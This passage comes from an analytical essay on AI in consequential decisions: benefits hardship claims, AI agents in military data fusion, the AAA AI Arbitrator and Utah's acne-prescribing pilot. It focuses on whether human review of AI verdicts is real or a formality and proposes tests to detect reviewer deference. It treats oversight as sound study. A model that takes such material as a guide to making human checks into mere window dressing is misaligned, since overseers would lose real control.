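Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Dombrovszki summarises the difficulties: programmers work in teams and may not know where their code will end up, commanders may understand the weapon even less, and punishing a machine makes little sense.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for deploying a system even if they cannot predict everything it does. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle, a police officer on patrol or a lawyer into court. In each case somebody relies on an agent they do not directly control, and law and morality already have rules for this. The comparison is imperfect because a soldier can also be blamed. If a robot cannot be blamed, all the responsibility must fall on the people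 who deployed it.

The reply works best where the office knows how often a program makes mistakes. If tests show that it wrongly refuses 3 claimants in 100, the head of an office with 2,000 claims a year should expect about 60 wrongful refusals. The head cannot say who those claimants will be, but can compare the figure with the officers' record, set up an appeal, and decide whether to use the program. The head chose to accept a known risk on the carer's behalf and can be asked to justify that choice, even though Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted her refusal in particular. If claimants start to differ from those in the tests, the head also has to find out whether the error rate still holds.

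Courts can also make a deployer pay without deciding who was to blame. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Gradient discusses a military version, in which commanders would be strictly liable for the harm their robots cause, even if they had not been careless. This gives victims somebody to pursue, but it may also punish a commander who did everything right. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the right question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible.

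Liability may also fall on someone with little power to prevent the harm. Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise machines can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame despite having only partial control. An officer who signs 1,000 recommendations a week would be in this position. An office can answer for its program only if whoever takes responsibility knows the program's error rate and has the power to stop using it.

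Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that responsibility can be hard to assign even when a machine is predictable. From 2015 to 2019 the government calculated welfare debts partly by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, which produced wrong figures for people whose wages varied, as the carer's do. In 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel" and referred some individuals for possible legal action. The averaging was simple arithmetic, so nobody could blame the errors on machine learning. Any gap in responsibility came from officials who did not act on warnings and from an organisation in which each person could blame another.

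In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" (Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*).

### Signs in behaviour

A decider's behavior can show whether it meets part of each of the three demands, but another part depends on unresolved questions about minds.

| Demand | Signs that testers could look for | What would remain unresolved |
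|---|---|---|
| Acts for moral reasons | Verdicts change with the claimant's circumstances, but not when someone rewards refusals | Whether the program has beliefs, or treats any fact as a reason |
| Cares about the outcome | It checks a doubtful care plan when no instruction requires it and checking makes its own task harder | Whether anything matters to the program |
| Can be held responsible | After justified criticism, it corrects the mistake and avoids it in similar files | Whether it deserves blame, or only needs correction |

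For the last row, The Gradient describes a mechanism called machine guilt, an internal state that represents having done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that leads the machine to revise how it judges similar actions. It need not be painful. Such a state might meet all of an office's practical needs, since criticising an officer is often meant to prevent the next mistake. But someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to feel bad would say that a machine with painless guilt has escaped punishment.

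People's willingness to blame a machine does not settle whether it deserves blame. In an experiment that The Gradient describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65% of them held it at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. But the researchers were secretly controlling Robovie, so many of these people were blaming a robot that did not choose its own actions.

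### Human judgment in military targeting

These demands matter most when a verdict kills someone, because no appeal can reverse it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) divides a military engagement into four steps: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Many modern weapons already automate three of these steps and leave people only the decision about whom to target. Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that this arrangement can leave people with very little to judge.

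The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into a single picture. Older software did this with goals and thresholds that people had fixed in advance. An agent built on a language model could take an order such as "find out which truck the hostage is on", work out what to look for, send another drone if the images were poor, and decide when to consult a person. It might pick a truck because three cameras showed a patch of blue that matched the hostage's clothes. Davidovic accepts that it is unclear how far armies have adopted such systems, but a US defence strategy from January 2026 calls for AI agents in battle management, including the kill chain.

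Her argument has four steps:

1. Whatever else human judgment in targeting involves, it must help to explain and justify why this target was struck and not another.
2. The explanation usually lies in which data reached the commander and how someone had interpreted them.
3. If an AI agent selects and interprets the data, a person's judgment no longer provides much of the explanation.
4. So using such agents for data fusion is incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that a draft international text requires.

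One objection is that a commander still approves the strike. Davidovic replies with a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but an innocent person faces trial mainly because of what the officer left out. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She answers that the agent makes too many choices too quickly, so the supervisors would need another AI system to check it. They would then be judging whether that system was working rather than whether the target was legitimate.

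The example supports her second step, but it also shows that the problem is older than AI. Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide what to pass on. When a human analyst leaves something out, a person's judgment still explains the strike, and that person can be blamed. Whether replacing the analyst with an AI agent matters therefore depends on why people want human judgment in targeting. Davidovic lists four reasons others have given: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Tests could weaken the safety objection by showing that an agent omits less than analysts do, but that would not answer an objection based on dignity.

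She thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, some fixed controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far a person's judgment can be from the outcome. She also warns against relying on human approval as the main safeguard where it has become "window dressing", because relying on it distracts from measures that might work.

Armies could use exercises to test whether commanders' approval of strikes has become a formality. They could give several commanders the same picture of a simulated battlefield, and then give each commander a picture that a different agent or analyst had assembled from the same raw data. If switching commanders changed 2 strikes in 100 and switching pictures changed 40, the commanders' judgment would have very little effect on who was killed.

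## People, machines and the two together on whole cases

Officers move back and forth between interpreting, weighing values and giving reasons. An officer weighing the carer's needs against fairness may realise that the answer depends on how long the brother will be ill, and go back to the file to find out. While drafting the letter, she may notice that her reason would also cover someone she refused last week. One could therefore object that judgment is a whole, so passing separate tests of its parts proves nothing.

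The objection has some merit, because a separate test reveals what kind of problem the decider faces. Testers who ask a program to list the relevant facts have already decided that finding facts is the difficulty. With a real file, the decider has to work out whether the problem is a missing page, an unclear phrase or a conflict of values.

But if the objection is right and judging takes something beyond the four activities, a program that can do only those four will do worse on whole files than its separate scores suggest. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of the tests of each activity, and a file goes well only if all four go well. If its failures always fall on the same files, it will succeed on 90% of all files. If no two failures fall on the same file, they will spoil 40% of the files and it will succeed on 60%. A result of 45% would be lower than the separate scores can explain, and would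 support the objection. Officers should take the same tests, since they may also do worse on whole files than their separate scores suggest.

### A trial with three arms

Medical researchers compare treatments by giving each one to a randomly chosen group of patients. The benefits office could run a similar trial by randomly assigning cases to an officer alone, a program alone, or an officer working with the program.

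The office would need claims that arrived after the program's training ended. It would change the names but leave in irrelevant material, such as phone notes about other matters. Every file would go through all three arms, with different officers in the two arms that use them. A clerk who knows the full facts would answer questions from any arm. The real claims would go through the usual process, so no claimant's money would depend on the trial.

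The third arm should copy the way the office plans to work. If an officer has 40 minutes to check a draft in the trial but only two minutes in the office, the trial will make her look like a much better reviewer than she will be in practice.

Assessors should not know who wrote each letter. In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, length and word choice helped people pick out GPT-4's answers. An editor would therefore put all the letters into one style and length, and a second editor would check that the edited letters kept every reason. The assessors would then guess the author of each letter. If they did much better than chance, the editing would have failed to hide the authorship.

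The panel should include managers, claimants' advisers and tribunal judges, because each group sees different mistakes. A manager may spot a waiver the rule does not allow, while an adviser may spot a refusal that ignores how people with irregular wages pay rent. The office should report each group's scores separately, since an average could hide that the managers liked a program and the advisers did not.

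Finally, an adviser playing the claimant would read each letter and send back one sound objection and one baseless one. All replies to these objections would go out after the same delay, because an answer within seconds could reveal that a program wrote it. The office could then calculate the challenge score for each arm. Posner's experiments gave judges and models the same cases, but did not test how they answered objections or have any judge work with a model.

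If the third arm did best, that might only be because the program supplied a second opinion, which another officer could also have given. To check this, an office that could afford it would add a group of officers working in pairs.

### Scoring files on which good judges differ

Good officers disagree about files like the carer's, so the trial cannot score every file against a single answer key. Before the trial starts, twelve good officers who take no other part in it could each decide every file independently. Where at least eleven agree, testers can score a participant's verdict on that file as right or wrong.

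Agreement with the officers is a poor measure of judgment on the other files. Suppose eight of the twelve officers would waive a debt and four would recover it. Two officers chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. A program that always gives the majority's answer will agree with 67% of the officers, so it will seem to judge better than they do even though it has only learned which answer is most common.

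On divided files, assessors should instead say whether a good officer could have sent the letter, and then grade the letter's reasons. The verdict should count as unacceptable only if most of the managers and most of the advisers reject it. Testers can also include pairs of divided files that differ only in something irrelevant. An officer may reasonably waive or recover the carer's debt, but not waive hers and recover the same debt from someone whose case differs only in the surname.

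The trial has to be large. If, on 120 files, assessors rejected 12 of the officers' letters and 6 of the program's, chance alone would produce a gap that big about one time in seven. At the same rejection rates on 500 files, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

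Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight and he has just broken his leg, the formula is wrong. But in 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula did so too often, and more of their changes were wrong than right.

These studies are about predictions, which researchers can check later, so they do not show that a formula could decide what counts as "exceptional". The broken leg is also a weaker argument for keeping a person involved than it used to be, because a formula with five inputs has no input for the leg, but a language model can read about it in a phone note. The argument still holds for facts that nobody records in the file, such as how the claimant looked when she came to the counter.

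### Beating the person and beating the better of the two

People often say that an officer and a program together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

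The comparisons use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Pairs of a person and an AI scored +0.64 compared with people alone, so the average pair did better than roughly three-quarters of people working alone. The pairs scored −0.23 compared with whichever was better, the person or the AI, so on average it would have been better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

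Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one study that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People working with the program were more accurate than people alone on both tasks, but they were more accurate than the program alone only on birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, while the program scored 73% alone. A company could truthfully advertise the improvement from 55% to 69% without mentioning that the program was more accurate by itself.

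The same pattern held across the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference.

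The type of task mattered too. Pairs showed a loss when they chose between fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something (+0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. An office might therefore have the officer decide the hardship verdict, which is a choice between options, and have the program write the letter. But writing out reasons is also how people find out their first impression was wrong, and an officer who never drafts a letter would lose that check.

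The averages cover very different experiments, and few of them used anything like a current language model. Comparing the pairs with either the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher, is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because choosing the higher score once the results are known partly rewards luck. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either alone, but that is too few experiments to rely on.

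Three later medical studies used language models. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases that required decisions about treatment and follow-up. There was often no single right answer, so experts scored the doctors' answers against a marking scheme. The study is one of the closest comparisons to the hardship case. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

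In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public invented medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people without them. Users often left out details the models needed. A benefits officer who types a three-line summary of a file into a program could get a worse answer for the same reason.

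The most encouraging result came from combining diagnoses that doctors and language models had made independently. In 2025 Nikolas Zöller and colleagues did this by formula for more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups did better than doctors alone or models alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Adding more models may not have the same benefit. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a test in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

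This evidence gives little support to the idea that a person must make the final decision for the verdict to be good. It does suggest that an office benefits when people form their own view before they see the program's.

### Testing the reviewer

Many organisations that use AI for decisions say that a person reviews those decisions. An organisation can find out what the reviewer adds by counting the outcomes of cases where the reviewer and the program disagree.

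Suppose a program decides 1,000 files on which good officers agree, and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 60 of its verdicts, correcting 35 mistakes and introducing 25 new ones. Together they get 910 right, one percentage point more than the program alone.

The reviewer is clearly not overriding at random, since 60 random overrides would have corrected about 6 mistakes and spoiled 54 right verdicts. But the net gain may still be luck. If each override were as likely to spoil a verdict as to correct one, the reviewer would still correct 35 or more of the 60 about one time in eight. At 15 minutes a file, the review also takes 250 hours, or 25 hours for each extra right verdict. That could be worth it if most of the corrections reversed wrongful refusals and most of the spoiled verdicts were wrongful waivers.

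The same reviewer could lower accuracy if the program improved. She catches 35% of its mistakes and spoils 2.8% of its right verdicts. If those rates stayed the same and the program got 980 files right, she would correct 7 mistakes and spoil 27 right verdicts, leaving 960 right. Lee's rule for challenges also applies here and puts the break-even point at a program accuracy of about 93%. Above that, the office would do better to have her review only the kinds of files the program most often gets wrong.

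If a reviewer rarely overrides the program, the program may be excellent or the reviewer may not be reading the drafts. To find out which, the office could put an error in 30 drafts, such as a reference to a care plan that ended in May, and count how many the reviewer catches. It would correct the rest before any letter goes out.

It could also give two groups of officers the same files with opposite drafts. If 85% waive the debt when the draft recommends waiver and 25% when it recommends recovery, the draft has moved the result by 60 percentage points. A difference that large on the same facts would mean that the program was doing most of the judging, even though the officers signed the letters.

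### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched its AI Arbitrator for construction disputes in late 2025. As National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describe it, a case goes through these steps:

1. Both sides agree to use the system, and upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
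2. The program summarises what each side has submitted, and they correct the summaries.
3. The association appoints a human arbitrator, to whom either side may object.
4. The program writes a summary of the whole case with a timeline and a list of issues, and the parties comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, and settles the issues for the program to analyse.
6. The program analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback.
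7. The program drafts an award.
8. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed, signs it and issues it.

The system takes only two-party disputes that the parties can argue on documents, which excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is lying. In May 2026 it took construction claims of up to $25,000, and the association has since opened it to commercial cases. Mondaq reports that the system's developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The association says the system cuts costs by at least 35% and time by 20 to 25%, but these figures don't measure the quality of the awards.

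The American Arbitration Association advertises "100% Human Judgment" and says that its AI program does not decide cases. But under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to the program making "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes a speaker who described the system as "designed to replicate a human judgment". All of these descriptions could be accurate if arbitrators often change the outcome, but "100% Human Judgment" is misleading if they almost never do.

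The parties cannot tell, because they never see the program's analysis of the issues or its draft award. The association could easily find out by comparing the drafts with the final awards. It could publish how often arbitrators reverse a draft, and have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts.

In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026), the American Arbitration Association explains why it keeps a person involved. It says that AI does not bring "lived legal judgment, professional responsibility, or institutional accountability" as a human arbitrator does. Only the first is a claim about capability. The other two would justify a human signature even if no arbitrator ever improved a draft, provided the arbitrator read it carefully enough to take responsibility for it.

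The human signature may also help make an award enforceable abroad. The New York Convention, under which most countries enforce foreign awards, covers awards "made by arbitrators", and according to Mondaq, a losing party might argue that an award drafted by AI does not qualify. As of May 2026, no court had ruled on this. The parties' consent at least distinguishes these awards from the annulled Quebec award, where nobody had agreed to let a program do the work.

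ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian company, describes a similar sequence differently. It says its aiADR program makes findings and "reaches a decision", and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. As described, the Canadian arbitrator checks a decision, while the American one makes it. How much the two roles actually differ depends on how often each arbitrator changes the result, which neither description states.

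### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah treats human review as something a program can eventually do without. On 5 October 2026, the state began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The program scores the acne, checks for reasons not to treat, such as pregnancy, and chooses from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne.

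HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the program sends it. For the next 400, the program sends prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews each week's decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, although *Becker's Hospital Review* described this last check as a weekly sample.

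To move to the next stage, the company must reach the required number of patients, and the program's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The program must also never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not have the drug.

The state was right to set a pass mark in advance, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a physician who sees the program's choice first may approve a cream she would not have chosen herself. If two physicians working separately would agree on 85% of patients, a 95% match with the program would be a sign that the reviewing physicians were deferring to it. Having them record their own choice first, for at least some patients, would solve this.

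The rule about hard stops also depends on how many patients have one. If only 5 of the first 100 have a hard stop and the program catches all 5, it could still miss as many as 45% of them in the long run. The state could test this properly by giving the program several hundred invented cases of patients who should not have the drug.

Monthly spot checks will miss some rare mistakes. If the program writes 10 bad prescriptions in a month and physicians check a tenth of that month's total, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. Accepting that risk is sensible for acne, because the side effects are usually mild and patients report on their skin every week, whereas a benefits office gets no such feedback on its decisions.

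Physicians have objected to the program's role. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools practising on their own can meet the standards doctors must meet. An earlier Utah pilot uses a program from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). HealthDay reports that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the acne reviews.

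### Who evaluates and who authorises

Hill's paper, published in October 2026, offers terms for comparing these arrangements. It starts from Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for making quick, cheap assessments inside other software. Hill separates prediction, which is estimating what is likely, from evaluation, which is measuring a case against a criterion. Organisational judgement is working out which considerations matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation is deciding whether that is enough to commit the organisation.

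| Function | AI Arbitrator | Acne pilot after the first 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Plays little part | The program, on which treatment should work |
| Evaluation | The program analyses each issue | The program scores the acne and checks for hard stops |
| Organisational judgement | The arbitrator settles the issues, and the program proposes a conclusion | People did most of it in advance, by choosing the drugs and exclusions |
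| Authorisation | The arbitrator signs each award | Regulators gave it in advance, for a whole class of prescriptions |

Hill argues that making evaluation easier does not make the other functions equally easy, and may even create more work for people. Suppose an office used to check 2,000 of its 20,000 payments by hand. A program now checks all 20,000 and flags 15% as doubtful, which leaves officers with 3,000 to review. Whoever sets the threshold for a flag also decides which claimants' payments a person reviews, although no job description has changed.

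More evaluation also cannot restore facts that an earlier summary left out. If the summary omits the brother's nights, ten programs that check the verdict against it can all approve the same mistake.

The paper is conceptual and has no new data, and Hill presents the growth in evaluation as a hypothesis. The line between evaluation and judgment is hard to draw for a rule as vague as the hardship rule. Checking whether a prescription is on a list of eight drugs is evaluation, but checking whether a claimant's hardship is "exceptional" requires the checker to decide what matters, so an office that hands over this check also hands over much of the judgment. Hill does not assume that people are better at the judgment that remains, and accepts that automated systems may eventually set some criteria themselves.

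### Losing the ability to judge

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman expect algorithms to become fairer than people at many decisions, but they give a reason to keep people judging even if machines make no mistakes. They draw on Aristotle, who held that people acquire practical wisdom by practice, much as they acquire a craft. If programs take over decisions about hiring, loans and punishment, people will have fewer occasions to practise. Eisikovits and Feldman fear that people will then judge less well in private life too, and will lose part of what it means to live well as a human being.

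They compare this to the effect of sentencing rules on Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer sentenced him to 11 months, less than the legal minimum, and let him out during the day to work. He served the sentence and found a new job, but a higher court ordered Forer to impose the minimum. She did, and then resigned. The story shows what she lost, but it leaves out the defendants whose judges had used the same freedom to be harsh.

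There is some evidence that people lose skills in this way. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also quite different from judging hardship.

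One objection is that a claimant should not have to accept a worse decision so that an officer can become wiser. Eisikovits and Feldman take this seriously, but answer that people value being able to judge as well as getting good results, and that society should at least discuss the trade. That is a fair request, but the benefit goes mainly to the officer, while the claimant gets the worse decision. People can also practise judgment as parents, friends, volunteers and jurors. Eisikovits and Feldman doubt that this will make up for what people lose at work, but they offer no measurements, and someone who spends all day approving a program's drafts may get little practice there anyway.

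A better argument for keeping officers in practice at deciding claims is that claimants need them. Good officers make up the panel that sets the standard for a program, and they are also the people who would notice if the program began refusing carers. If nobody in an office has decided a hardship claim unaided for ten years, the office may be unable to tell a good program from a bad one.

An office could protect this ability with little harm to claimants by having officers decide one file in ten without seeing the program's verdict. A second officer would settle any disagreement between the first officer and the program before the letter went out. If officers were wrong on 10% of files and the program on 5%, this practice would add 5 wrong verdicts in every 1,000 files without the second officer, and should add fewer with one. It would also keep giving the office independent human verdicts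 for testing the program, which it could not get from officers who only sign the program's drafts.
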